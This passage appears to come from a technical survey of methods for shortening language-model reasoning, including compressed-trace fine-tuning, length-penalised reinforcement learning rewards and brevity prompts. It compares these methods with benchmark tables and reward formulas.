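In *C3oT*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 shorten the worked solutions in four datasets. They prompted it for the shortest version that kept the key information and added nothing new. They then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-Chat on both versions of each solution, with an instruction before the question to give either a detailed thought process or one "as brief" as possible. At test time they always used the brief instruction.

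The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and on StrategyQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge. Kang and colleagues use "compression rate" to mean the reduction rate, the opposite of the usual meaning.

| Training traces | GSM8K accuracy | Length saved | StrategyQA accuracy | Length saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long only | 37.4% | – | 69.7% | – |
| Short only | 31.0% | 58.6% | 67.6% | 38.0% |
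| Both, with no distinguishing instruction | 34.5% | 35.6% | 70.0% | 9.5% |
| Both, with different instructions (C3oT) | 36.9% | 56.7% | 72.4% | 42.0% |

Training on GPT-4's short versions alone lowered the GSM8K score by 6.4 points. Adding the long versions recovered almost all of that loss while the output stayed short. Kang and colleagues believe the model learns to reason from the long traces and can then use that ability when it writes short ones. This is consistent with Liu and colleagues' experiment, in which mixed training also helped.

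When Kang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to remove between 50% and 100% of each reasoning trace, accuracy fell as the cuts deepened. The most heavily cut traces were no longer grammatical, and at that point C3oT did little better than training on short traces alone. It did much better when they chose a length for each training question, using the shortest at which a model trained on similar traces could still answer correctly. This version shortened the reasoning on GSM8K by 70.8% and scored 40.9%, more than the model trained on long traces.

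Rewriting every trace with a powerful model is expensive. *Abstract What Varies, Reuse Longer Patterns* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reduces the cost by reusing edits. The method replaces names, numbers and formulas with blanks, groups sentences that then look alike, and has a model rewrite one example from each group. A program applies the same edit to the rest of the group and fills the blanks back in. Compared with rewriting each trace separately, this cut the cost by a median of 90.7% and lowered accuracy by a median of 1.21 points.

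### Combining rewriting with token deletion

Fan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CtrlCoT*, first shorten the steps and then delete tokens from the result:

1. A language model receives each training question with its correct answer and writes a detailed, a standard and a concise solution. It also condenses a human-written solution into an "ultra-concise" one.
2. A version of LLMLingua-2 deletes tokens from the ultra-concise solutions, at target ratios from 0.3 to 1.0. Fan and colleagues had retrained it on 1,000 mathematical traces shortened by GPT-4, so that it would keep numbers and operators.
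3. They fine-tune a generator on these clipped solutions for one part of the training set. The generator then writes fresh solutions to the remaining questions.
4. They pool the correct solutions from steps 1 and 3, label each with its token count, and fine-tune the final model to answer in approximately the number of tokens requested.

Step 3 is meant to replace clipped fragments with fluent text. It isn't obvious why a generator trained on fragments would write fluently, but the generator is prompted to produce coherent reasoning, and the paper's example of the final model's output is in full sentences.

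The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH-500. The unmodified model scored 71.2% with 575 tokens.

| Shortening | CtrlCoT accuracy | Tokens | TokenSkip accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 58.0% | 226 | 50.4% | 326 |
| Medium | 60.4% | 267 | 58.4% | 376 |
| Light | 68.8% | 429 | 64.2% | 437 |
| Lightest | 70.6% | 449 | 69.6% | 520 |

CtrlCoT was more accurate with fewer tokens in every row, but strong shortening still lowered accuracy by 13 points compared with the unmodified model. Its advantage was small on easy problems with a larger model. On GSM8K with the 14-billion-parameter version, its strong setting scored 90.7% with 139 tokens, and TokenSkip scored 90.4% with 158. On MATH-500, the unmodified 7-billion-parameter model scored 71.0% with 514 tokens when asked to write less. With light shortening, CtrlCoT used 65 fewer tokens than that but was 0.4 points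 less accurate.

All three additions to plain token deletion helped. At the strong setting on MATH-500, accuracy fell from 58.0% to 51.4% without the rewritten solutions, to 52.0% with the ordinary LLMLingua-2, and to 54.2% when the final model learned directly from the clipped text. Control over length was loose, as the 226-token result came from a request for 150 tokens. Fan and colleagues chose the requested lengths separately for each model and benchmark.

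### Steps and tokens under the same conditions

CtrlCoT and TokenSkip differ in so many ways that we can't tell from their results whether it is better to delete steps or tokens. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed one choice at a time in *When Compression Helps and When It Hurts*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on two sets of traces: 5,000 short ones from the Natural Reasoning dataset, and a smaller set of long ones from LIMO, which contains extended solutions to hard problems. For mathematics, they used GSM8K and MATH-500 to test models trained on short traces, and MATH-500 and two sets of competition problems (AMC23 and AIME24) for long ones. The general tests were GPQA Diamond, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro, which covers a broad range of academic subjects. They repeated parts of the study with Qwen2.5 models.

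The deletion experiments compared three importance scores: LLMLingua-2, entropy, and surprisal (the measure that Selective Context uses). Each score ranked either single words or whole steps, and a step's score was the average over its tokens. The table shows mathematics accuracy after training on the shortened traces. Training on uncut traces gave 67.1%.

| Score | Words, ratio 0.9 | Words, 0.7 | Words, 0.5 | Steps, ratio 0.9 | Steps, 0.7 | Steps, 0.5 |
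|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMLingua-2 | 64.6% | 59.4% | 49.0% | 65.2% | 61.7% | 50.1% |
| Entropy | 64.6% | 46.3% | 31.2% | 63.7% | 58.3% | 46.5% |
| Surprisal | 63.2% | 42.2% | 33.3% | 64.0% | 58.5% | 45.0% |

(The paper's main results table seems to have its "Step" and "Token" headings swapped. The assignment here agrees with its follow-up experiments.)

The choice of score matters much more for deleting words than for deleting steps. At a ratio of 0.5, the gap between the best and worst scores is 17.8 points for words and 5.1 for steps. With LLMLingua-2, deleting words and deleting steps work about equally well.

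Lyu and colleagues explain the results for words by looking at which words each score removes. When deleting 30% of the text, entropy and surprisal removed 30% of the mathematical symbols, numbers and logical terms. LLMLingua-2 removed only 15% of them, and mostly deleted common words such as "the" and "of". Losing these symbols and terms also harmed what the models wrote after training. One model trained with surprisal copied the inequality 2(x − 1) < 8 as 2(x1) < 8 and got the wrong answer.

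A further experiment supports this explanation. When Lyu and colleagues stopped the surprisal method from deleting any mathematical tokens, accuracy at a ratio of 0.5 rose from 33.3% to 60.8%, above LLMLingua-2's 49.0%. The traces that kept these tokens may also have been longer, so better token selection might not explain the whole rise.

Their explanation for steps is that all three scores find the same "reasoning backbone". They measured agreement by taking the steps that at least one of two scores kept and calculating the share that both kept. For entropy and LLMLingua-2, this was 0.75 when each kept 90% of the steps, 0.53 at 70% and 0.36 at 50%. But two scores that each keep a share k of the steps at random would agree on about

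k² / (2k − k²) = k / (2 − k)

which gives 0.82, 0.54 and 0.33. Entropy and LLMLingua-2 therefore agreed about as often as chance would predict. Entropy and surprisal agreed far more (0.78 at 50%), but both come from the same kind of next-token prediction. The similar accuracies fit better with the other part of Lyu and colleagues' account, that many steps are interchangeable. Deleting half of them still cost at least 17 points, so many of the steps were not redundant.

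Deletion harmed accuracy less with long traces. At a ratio of 0.5, mathematics accuracy was between 23.4% and 28.7% for all the scores and both units, against 27.1% with uncut traces. About 30% of the steps in long traces were reflective ones such as "let me check", compared with 0.6% in short traces. Changing how many of these reflective steps the program deleted, while keeping the total number of deleted steps fixed, made little difference to accuracy.

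### How much rewriting is too much

Lyu and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrite traces in four ways:

- Trimming removes redundant words and keeps every step in order.
- Editing can delete, shorten or merge steps.
- Fusing keeps only the key information and can combine several steps into a new statement.
- Template replacement discards the original reasoning and writes a new solution under headings such as "Analysis" and "Reflection".

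The table shows accuracy after training on short traces with a target ratio of 0.5. "Copied text" is the median share of the new trace that repeats the original in runs of at least five tokens.

| Rewriting | Copied text | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Llama-3.1-8B, general | Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.1% | 35.4% | 75.3% | 40.1% |
| Trimming | 64% | 68.1% | 38.2% | 76.8% | 39.5% |
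| Editing | 23% | 58.8% | 40.6% | 76.2% | 40.2% |
| Fusing | 12% | 58.0% | 22.9% | 71.7% | 40.1% |
| Template replacement | 4% | 49.4% | 43.4% | not tested | not tested |

For Llama, mathematics accuracy falls as the rewriting departs further from the original. Length could explain part of this, because Gemini kept 76% of the text when trimming but only 57% when editing at the same target. It can't explain all of it, because at a target of 0.9, editing kept 94% of the text and accuracy was still only 59.0%. Restructuring a solution therefore seems to do harm even when the solution gets hardly any shorter.

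For example, one problem was to find f(−2) + f(−1) + f(0) for f(x) = (3x − 2)/(x − 2). The model trained on trimmed traces substituted the three values and correctly got 14/3. The model trained on templates wrote in its analysis that f is undefined at x = 2, and wrongly answered that the whole sum was undefined.

General questions often allow several lines of reasoning, and Lyu and colleagues suggest that heavy rewriting can remove noise from them. Template replacement raised Llama's accuracy on general questions by 8 points, and all four kinds of rewriting raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's from 33.6% to between 41.0% and 48.7%. But the benefit isn't reliable. Fusing raised Llama's accuracy from 35.4% to 43.0% at a target of 0.9 but lowered it to 22.9% at 0.5, and Qwen2.5-7B gained almost nothing.

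On long traces, the ordering for mathematics disappeared. At a target of 0.5, Llama's average accuracy was 20.9% with trimming, 23.9% with editing, 21.2% with fusing and 23.2% with templates. Two of the three tests are small competition sets, so differences of this size may be noise. Rewriting also introduced errors. In a sample of long traces, 14% of the template versions reached a different final answer from the original.

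### Short training traces and long outputs

The training ratio is the retained ratio of the training traces. The inference ratio compares how much the model writes on new questions after training on cut traces with how much it writes after training on uncut ones, and only this ratio affects what a user pays.

When Llama was trained on short traces, deleting steps at a target ratio of 0.5 made its mathematics outputs 49% to 53% as long as the baseline, almost exactly the target. Deleting words made them 57% to 72% as long. With long training traces, the outputs were 60% to 72% as long with step deletion and 70% to 81% with word deletion. Of the methods that rewrite long traces, only template replacement shortened the outputs at the same target, to 78% of the baseline length. Trimming, editing and fusing lengthened them by 13%, 22% and 31% respectively, relative to the baseline.

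Lyu and colleagues conclude that models trained on long traces keep "verbose habits" even when the examples are concise. This could be because half of a long trace still contains attempts, expressions of doubt and restarts. A model that learns this pattern may keep going on a new question until it no longer expresses doubt, however short the examples were. Another possible reason is that Lyu and colleagues used fewer examples and a learning rate one fifth as high for long traces, so the model may have learned less from the shortening. They didn't test these explanations separately.

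The problem also occurred with short traces. The table lists cases from the paper's appendix in which a target ratio of 0.7 made mathematics outputs longer than the baseline.

| Model | Training traces | Method | Output length relative to baseline | Accuracy, baseline to shortened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Short | Word deletion, surprisal | 1.37 | 75.3% to 15.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Short | Word deletion, LLMLingua-2 | 1.21 | 75.3% to 74.1% |
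| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Short | Step deletion, entropy | 1.03 | 75.3% to 74.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Short | Trimming | 1.07 | 67.1% to 66.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Long | Editing | 1.08 | 27.1% to 22.3% |

In the surprisal case, the training traces had lost so many symbols that the model could barely do mathematics, which may be why its outputs were so long. That can't explain the LLMLingua-2 case, where accuracy hardly changed but the outputs were 21% longer. A developer who looked only at the training data would have expected them to be about 30% shorter.

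## Rewarding short correct answers in reinforcement learning

Experiments by Lyu and colleagues showed that training on short traces does not reliably produce short outputs. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the reward depends on the length of the model's own answers.

### One training round

Most of these methods use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. For each question, one round goes as follows:

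1. The model writes a group of answers, often 8 or 16.
2. A program checks whether each final answer is right, counts the tokens, and calculates a reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. Training adjusts the model's weights so that every token of an answer with a positive advantage becomes more likely. Tokens of an answer with a negative advantage become less likely.

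Suppose a group has two right answers, of 2,000 and 6,000 tokens, and two wrong ones, of 1,000 and 7,000. If the reward depends only on correctness, both right answers have an advantage of 1 and both wrong ones −1, regardless of length. If the reward is instead 1 − 0.0001L for a right answer of L tokens and 0 for a wrong one, the right answers get 0.8 and 0.4. The advantages are then 1.5 and 0.3 for the right answers and −0.9 for each wrong one, so training reinforces the short right answer five times as strongly as the long one.

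### Five reward designs

In the formulas below, R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and L is the answer's length in tokens. The notation mostly follows *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026), which restates several of the designs in a common form.

L1 puts a requested length in the prompt and penalises the distance from it:

R − α·|L − L_requested|

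Answers lose reward for being either too short or too long. The user can request a different length for each question, as with TokenSkip's γ.

Arora and Zanette, in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025), compare an answer with the others in its group:

R·(1 − α·s((L − L_mean) / L_sd))

Here L_mean and L_sd are the mean and standard deviation of the group's lengths, and s is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A wrong answer receives a reward of 0 regardless of its length.

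Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was trained with a reward that places each answer between the shortest and longest in its group:

R + α·(0.5 − (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min))

For a wrong answer, the length term can lower the reward but not raise it.

O1-Pruner, whose paper also introduced the Accuracy-Efficiency Score, makes the comparison with a reference model, which is the model before training. Sampling from that model gives a usual length and accuracy for each question, and the reward is

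L_reference / L − 1 + λ·(R − R_reference)

In this notation, ThinkPrune's reward is R if L is within a cap that tightens during training, and 0 otherwise. The cap might fall from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000.

The table applies each formula to the four answers from the example. The coefficients are illustrative.

| Design and setting | Right, 2,000 | Right, 6,000 | Wrong, 1,000 | Wrong, 7,000 |
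|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, 2,000 tokens requested, α = 0.0003 | 1.00 | −0.20 | −0.30 | −1.50 |
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi k1.5, α = 0.4 | 1.13 | 0.87 | 0 | −0.20 |
| O1-Pruner, reference 4,000 tokens and 50% right, λ = 2 | 2.00 | 0.67 | 2.00 | −1.43 |
| ThinkPrune, cap of 4,000 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

O1-Pruner's formula gives the very short wrong answer the same reward as the short right one, because the length ratio has no upper limit. A larger λ would give the right answer the higher reward.

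### Why the coefficients have no common scale

L1's α sets the reward lost per token. At α = 0.0003, every 100 tokens beyond the requested length lower the reward by 0.03, whatever the question. In Kimi k1.5's formula, α is the difference in reward between the longest and shortest correct answers in a group. At α = 0.4, 100 extra tokens lower the reward by 0.007 if the group's lengths span 6,000 tokens, and by 0.07 if they span 600. Like Kimi k1.5's, Arora and Zanette's α has no unit, but it applies to length measured in standard deviations. ThinkPrune caps the number of tokens, so 100 extra tokens either leave the reward unchanged or remove all of it. O1-Pruner's λ multiplies accuracy instead of length, so raising it gives brevity less relative weight.

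Converting one coefficient into another would therefore require knowing how much the lengths in each group vary, which differs between questions and changes during training.

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, so the weight on the length term has no effect when every answer in the group is correct. The rewards then differ only in their length term, and multiplying that term by 20 also multiplies the standard deviation by 20, which leaves the advantages unchanged. On questions that the model always answers correctly, a weight of 0.01 therefore favours short answers as strongly as a weight of 0.2.

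### When giving up pays better

A strong length penalty can cause length collapse, in which the model's outputs shrink until it can no longer solve the problems. Suppose a correct answer of L tokens earns a reward of 1 − αL and an empty answer earns 0. With α = 0.0003, a correct solution that needs 4,000 tokens earns 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, so training favors the empty answer.

Feng, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, derive the general limit. If the shortest correct solution to a question takes L* tokens, solving it pays only when

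α < 1 / L*

At α = 0.0003, the limit is 3,333 tokens. A smaller α allows longer solutions but does little to discourage waste on easy questions. A 16,000-token solution is worthwhile only if α is below 0.0000625, and 500 wasted tokens then lower the reward by only 0.03. L1 has a similar limit, but it applies to the difference between the length a question needs and the length the user requested.

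Staying within this limit is not enough, because GRPO compares each answer's reward with the group's mean. At α = 0.00015, the 6,000-token right answer in the example earns 0.1, more than either wrong answer. But the group's mean is 0.2, so the answer's advantage is negative and training makes it less likely. *DRPO* (2025) identifies this as the root cause of accuracy losses in such training, and proposes a method in which a long right answer always gets a positive signal, though a weaker one than a short right answer gets. Li and colleagues show that in ordinary GRPO, when almost every answer in a group is right, at least one right answer must have an advantage of zero or less, however small the penalty coefficient.

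Another weakness of Kimi k1.5's formula is that its length term also applies to wrong answers. If every answer in a group is wrong, the shorter ones earn 0 and the longer ones earn less, so the model learns only to give shorter wrong answers. When Li and colleagues trained a model with this reward, the model collapsed, and they left it out of their results. They attribute the collapse to this use of the length term.

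### Coefficient sweeps

Bian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpThink*, varied only the reward for long correct answers and measured how accuracy and answer length changed. Their method records the shortest correct answer the model has given to each training question. A correct answer up to 10% longer than that record gets a reward of 1, a longer correct answer gets a reduced reward, and a wrong answer gets 0. The table shows the effect of changing the reduced reward on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model used in many of these studies. AIME24 has only 30 problems.

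| Reward for a long right answer | AIME24 accuracy | Tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 27.9% | 12,019 | 81.0% | 4,636 |
| 0.7 | 35.8% | 7,557 | 84.8% | 2,343 |
| 0.5 | 28.8% | 5,350 | 82.2% | 1,417 |
| 0.3 | 16.9% | 2,781 | 70.4% | 651 |
| 0 | 7.9% | 1,510 | 43.6% | 314 |

At a setting of 0, a long correct answer earns no more than a wrong one, and the model collapses. Lowering the setting from 0.5 to 0.3 is enough to push MATH-500 accuracy well below the unmodified model's. Bian and colleagues chose 0.5. A setting of 0.7 was more accurate on four of their five mathematics benchmarks but used 41% to 76% more tokens.

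The record can only fall, so if the model once guesses an answer in a few tokens, that guess sets the target for the rest of training. This may partly explain why low settings do so much damage. By about step 55 of an early run, the average record was near 1,000 tokens, while the model's answers still averaged about 6,300.

Li and colleagues compared two caps and two weights on the same small model. Their own method, GR³, multiplies the reward by a factor that falls as an answer gets longer relative to its group:

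R / (1 + α·L / L_mean)

At α = 0.33, a correct answer of average length receives a reward of 0.75, and one twice as long receives 0.60. The table shows results after 800 training steps. Before training, the model scored 30.0% on AIME24 with 16,531 tokens and 83.9% on MATH-500 with 5,399 tokens.

| Reward | AIME24 accuracy | Tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 41.0% | 12,885 | 87.2% | 5,788 |
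| Cap of 8,000 | 34.8% | 6,684 | 87.6% | 2,918 |
| Cap of 4,000 | 32.5% | 3,419 | 86.5% | 1,438 |
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.01 | 41.4% | 9,544 | 76.0% | 1,349 |
| Arora and Zanette, α = 0.2 | 41.3% | 10,412 | 60.5% | 1,265 |
| GR³, α = 0.33 | 44.0% | 8,760 | 88.7% | 2,405 |

The tighter cap saves more tokens but lowers accuracy more on the hard problems, with little effect on MATH-500. Even with the tighter cap, the model is more accurate on AIME24 than before training, but 8.5 points less accurate than after the same training without a length penalty. ExpThink's paper has no control run without a length penalty, so some of the method's accuracy gains at the milder settings may come from the additional training on mathematics.

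Making the weight on Arora and Zanette's length penalty 20 times as large barely changes the length of answers, possibly because the weight cancels out in groups where every answer is right. Li and colleagues fault the division by the standard deviation of length. The model's answers to an easy question are all about equally long, so a few extra tokens count as a large deviation and draw a heavy penalty. The penalty is mild on hard questions, where lengths vary widely. In one case, the trained model had to rotate 7 + 2i by 90 degrees. It wrote a single line of algebra and answered −2i instead of −2 + 7i.

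When rewards depend only on whether an answer is right or wrong, multiplying them by a length factor is equivalent to applying a length penalty only to right answers, as Li and colleagues show. Arora and Zanette's reward also penalizes only right answers, so GR³'s better results here probably come from how it measures length. GR³ scales length by the group's mean, which doesn't shrink towards zero on easy questions as the standard deviation used by Arora and Zanette can.

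Li and colleagues also varied α in GR³. Setting it to 1.0 made answers much shorter but raised accuracy only slightly above the untrained model's. Lowering it from 0.33 to 0.2 and 0.1 made answers longer, with only marginal or inconsistent gains in accuracy. They chose α without a full sweep by running a short trial and taking the largest value at which a correct answer of average length almost always kept a non-negative advantage.

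A simple length cap can still greatly reduce token use. DLER, a 2025 method built around a fixed cap, also adjusts the cap to difficulty and merges only selected weight changes into the original model. In Li and colleagues' tests, DLER's 7-billion-parameter model used 3,272 tokens on AIME24, compared with 13,213 for the original, and accuracy fell from 52.4% to 49.5%. On MATH-500, token use fell from 3,994 to 1,650, and accuracy rose from 92.1% to 93.2%.

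### Adjusting the penalty to the question

Since hard questions need longer answers, several methods relax the penalty on them. PACE estimates difficulty from the pass rate ρ, the share of the group's answers that are right, and subtracts

(1 − cos(πρ/2)) · (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min)

from the correctness reward. The multiplier is 0.08 when a quarter of the answers are right, 0.29 when half are, and 1 when all are. PACE also protects the beginning of the trace. For the first 100 training steps, each answer starts with text from the original model's shortest correct solution. This opening is at first 512 tokens long and shrinks to nothing over those steps.

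Removing the difficulty adjustment lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.7% to 42.5% on AIME24 and from 93.1% to 80.2% on MATH-500. The answers were about as long as before, so stronger shortening doesn't explain the loss. Removing the protected opening lowered the two scores to 45.6% and 90.2%. With both removed, accuracy was 96% on the easiest level of MATH-500 and 7% on the hardest. A protected opening of 1,024 tokens did worse than one of 512 because it often contained the whole solution, so the model could copy the answer from it.

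Feng and colleagues justify the adjustment with their limit on α, but that limit applies to a per-token penalty. PACE's own length term never exceeds 1, so a correct answer can't score below an empty incorrect one. The losses without the adjustment more likely come from comparing answers within a group, where a long correct answer can score below the group's mean.

Bian and colleagues adjust for difficulty by dividing the advantage by the number of right answers in the group instead of by the standard deviation. This gives questions the model seldom solves more influence on training. When they restored the standard deviation, the model wrote 1.3 to 1.8 times as many tokens and was more accurate on AIME24 (35.4% against 28.8%) but less accurate on MATH-500 (77.4% against 82.2%). Changing the divisor scales all the advantages in a group equally, so it changes how much each question counts without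 changing the balance between correctness and brevity within a question. This conflicts with their argument that their version puts correctness first on hard questions and brevity first on easy ones.

A separate token budget for each question seems the most direct solution. Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026), in *The Halt Vector*, tested the idea before training anything. They took 3,000 questions with eight stored answers each and counted the questions on which all eight would earn the same reward, since GRPO learns nothing from those. With one budget for all questions, the share was about 52%. When each question had its own budget, the 30th percentile of the lengths of its right answers, the share fell to about 1%. (The model got 17.4% of the questions wrong every time, so the second reward must also have distinguished between wrong answers.)

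The improvement hardly carried over to training. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter model on AMC problems.

| Reward | Accuracy | Thinking tokens | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 81.3% | 6,280 | – |
| One length penalty for all questions | 80.3% | 5,911 | 5.9% |
| Budget per question, best version | 83.0% | 5,996 | 4.5% |
| Budget per question, full data | 79.2% | 6,264 | 0.3% |

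Training had appeared to be working, since the budgets fell by 30% to 60% and shorter correct answers consistently had higher advantages. Jayabahu and Adeleke's explanation is that the reward is a single number for a trace of about 5,000 tokens, which gives the model very little information about where it should have stopped. In attempts where the model seemed sure of the right answer and then reasoned its way to a wrong one, the plain penalty cut the text after that point from 6,369 tokens to 2,289, but the median attempt became 7.7% longer.

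They conclude that a reward for the finished answer can only trim the longest traces. That is too general, because PACE and GR³ cut the average output length of the same 7-billion-parameter model by more than half on some benchmarks. Their experiment does show that a reward can look good on stored answers and still barely shorten the model's output.

### The whole recipe under one protocol

In *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared choices of training data, reward and optimisation under a common protocol, using about 200,000 GPU-hours. Most runs trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with GRPO on mathematics questions. The model could write up to 16,000 tokens per attempt, but only correct answers of at most 4,000 tokens earned a reward. They then tested the model on five mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark with token caps of 2,000, 4,000,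 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000.

Training went through two phases regardless of the reward. In the first, length adaptation, the average attempt fell from about 6,000 tokens to about 2,000. In the second, reasoning refinement, length stayed level while accuracy changed and often recovered. A developer who stops training as soon as the outputs are short may therefore lose accuracy that more training would have restored.

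Wu and colleagues compared four rewards: the plain cap, Kimi k1.5's formula, and two versions of a method called Laser. The basic version adds 0.4 to the usual reward for correct answers below the target length. Laser-D also gives 0.4 to wrong answers above the target, to encourage longer attempts at questions the model can't yet solve.

The ranking of the rewards depended on the token limit used in testing. With a limit of 2,000 tokens, Kimi k1.5's reward did best because it produced outputs short enough to finish. With a limit of 32,000, the accuracy of models trained with it stagnated or collapsed, while the accuracy of those trained with Laser fell at first and then recovered. A test with a tight limit can therefore favour a model that has lost the ability to solve harder problems at length.

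Easy training questions worked better than hard ones. The researchers divided the questions by whether the untrained model solved them in more than half of eight attempts. Training on the hard questions made the outputs collapse, and accuracy fell sharply. Training on the easy questions was stable and worked as well as training on all the questions, even on the difficult AIME25 problems.

Wu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the scarcity of right answers, a problem made worse by how GRPO calculates advantages. If one answer in four is right, its advantage is 1.7, but if three are right, each has an advantage of 0.6. On hard questions, a single short right answer therefore has a large effect, even if it was partly luck. One model trained on hard questions stopped double-checking its work. Sampling 24 answers per question instead of 8 made answers shorten faster and improved accuracy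 in mathematics, but it made little difference in programming and took more computing time.

They also tried leaving some answers out of the update, so that those answers didn't change any probabilities. In the table, "short" means at most 4,000 tokens, and a dash marks the answers left out.

| Short right | Long right | Short wrong | Long wrong | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Stable training, short outputs |
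| 1 | – | 0 | 0 | Higher accuracy, somewhat longer outputs |
| 1 | 0 | – | – | Length collapse after about 400 steps |
| 1 | – | – | 0 | Similar collapse |
| 1 | – | 0 | – | Long outputs return after about 200 steps, nearly all wrong |

In both collapsed runs, every answer that received a reward of 1 was short and every answer that received 0 was long, so the model could score well by writing short answers, whether or not they were correct. In the last run, long wrong answers received no penalty, so the model could avoid being penalized for a wrong answer by making it longer.

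A simpler change gave the best trade-off: stopping every attempt at 4,000 tokens during training as well. This is close to ThinkPrune with one fixed cap. The model still earns rewards for the same correct answers, but the cap reduces how much longer its failed attempts are than its successful ones. This weakens the misleading link between short answers and correct ones that the model would otherwise learn.

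Wu and colleagues applied the resulting recipe to the Qwen3 models. The table gives some of the AIME25 results before and after training. The third column is the share of problems with at least one right answer in eight attempts.

| Model | Accuracy | Solved at least once in 8 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 13.3% to 24.6% | 26.7% to 36.7% | 14,900 to 8,900 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 45.4% to 46.7% | 66.7% to 70.0% | 9,100 to 4,800 |
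| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 60.8% to 60.8% | 83.3% to 76.7% | 6,900 to 5,100 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 84.2% to 86.3% | 96.7% to 96.7% | 17,300 to 14,800 |

The 30-billion-parameter Instruct model kept its average accuracy, but the number of problems it solved at least once in eight attempts fell by two. That may be chance, since there were only 30 problems. The largest thinking model saved just 14.5%, but it had a looser cap and fewer training steps than the smallest one, so size may not be the reason.

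Training for brevity on mathematics also shortened responses in other subjects. On a private test covering ten domains, the 30-billion-parameter Instruct model's token count fell from 5,622 to 3,735, and its average accuracy fell from 25.2% to 24.9%.

### Penalising only part of the trace

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage. If a long correct answer gets a negative advantage, training therefore makes the model less likely to write the useful steps as well as the repetitions.

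Length rewards seem to remove more repetition than useful reasoning. After ExpThink's training, traces had 63% fewer steps, and the words "But" and "Wait" appeared 79% and 86% less often. TokenSkip, in contrast, left the number of steps about the same. In PACE, the share of steps that advanced the solution rose from 61.5% to 72.5%, while the shares spent on reflection and verification fell. These shares are approximate because a language model labelled the steps.

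Some newer methods apply the penalty more selectively. *Correct, Concise and Complete* (2026) penalises only the tokens after the first correct answer and encourages further checking only when it helps. The method shortened outputs by 28% for 8-billion-parameter models and 40% for 32-billion-parameter ones, with accuracy losses of 1.6 and 2.5 points. It also includes supervised fine-tuning, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the targeted penalty.

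*REChart* (2026), which trains models to edit charts, rewards only the last segment of reasoning before the answer. It has the model answer with and without that segment, scores how well each chart matches the desired result, and gives the segment credit if it improved the chart. This requires an extra answer for every attempt, but it directly tests whether the segment helped.

A language model can also judge the reasoning. ConciseRL, which the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes, rewards traces that the judge finds compact and free of unnecessary steps. One version gives this reward only when the answer is correct.

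Jayabahu and Adeleke trained the stopping decision directly, without a reward. They found a direction in the model's internal activations that, when added during generation, makes the model finish sooner. For each of 24 questions, they located the earliest point in the reasoning at which the model answered correctly if forced to answer. They then fine-tuned the model so that its activations from that point on resembled those produced by adding the direction. On five test sets, the fine-tuned model wrote 20% to 24% fewer thinking tokens, and accuracy changed by between −2.0 and +2.7 points. It cut more from traces with more unnecessary reasoning, with a correlation of 0.70 (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.85). They tested only one model, and they acknowledge that a well-tuned length penalty is at least as efficient.

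## Shortening reasoning without retraining

All the methods described so far change a model's weights. Users who can only prompt a commercial model can't do that, but they can ask for shorter reasoning. Anyone who runs an open model can also monitor the reasoning as the model writes it and stop it early.

### Asking for brevity

Brevity prompts limit the form of the reasoning, its length, or both. Chain of Draft limits each step to five words, so a trace for the problem about Leo's age might read "Marcus: 26 − 5 = 21. Leo: 2 × 21 = 42." Sketch-of-Thought has three shorthand styles (chains of key ideas, equations with labelled variables, and experts' abbreviations), and a small separate model picks one based on the question. Other prompts state a token budget, such as "Use at most 50 tokens."

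*How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (Lee, Che and Peng, 2025) compared 31 prompts on five models and three sets of mathematics problems. Some prompts limited the reasoning to a number of words, letters, tokens or steps. Others changed only its form, for example by forbidding spaces or asking for Chinese. The table shows some results on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro.

| Prompt | GPT-4o | Tokens | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Tokens | Llama 3.3 70B | Tokens |
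|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only give the final answer | 42% | 10 | 48% | 8 | 43% | 20 |
| Think step-by-step | 81% | 586 | 81% | 324 | 74% | 552 |
| Be concise | 80% | 415 | 78% | 227 | 77% | 443 |
| Only use bullet points | 75% | 185 | 76% | 167 | 70% | 194 |
| Only use numbers or equations | 79% | 222 | 77% | 130 | 63% | 304 |
| Do not use proper grammar | 79% | 189 | 77% | 173 | 68% | 217 |
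| Respond in Chinese | 75% | 326 | 76% | 311 | 74% | 363 |

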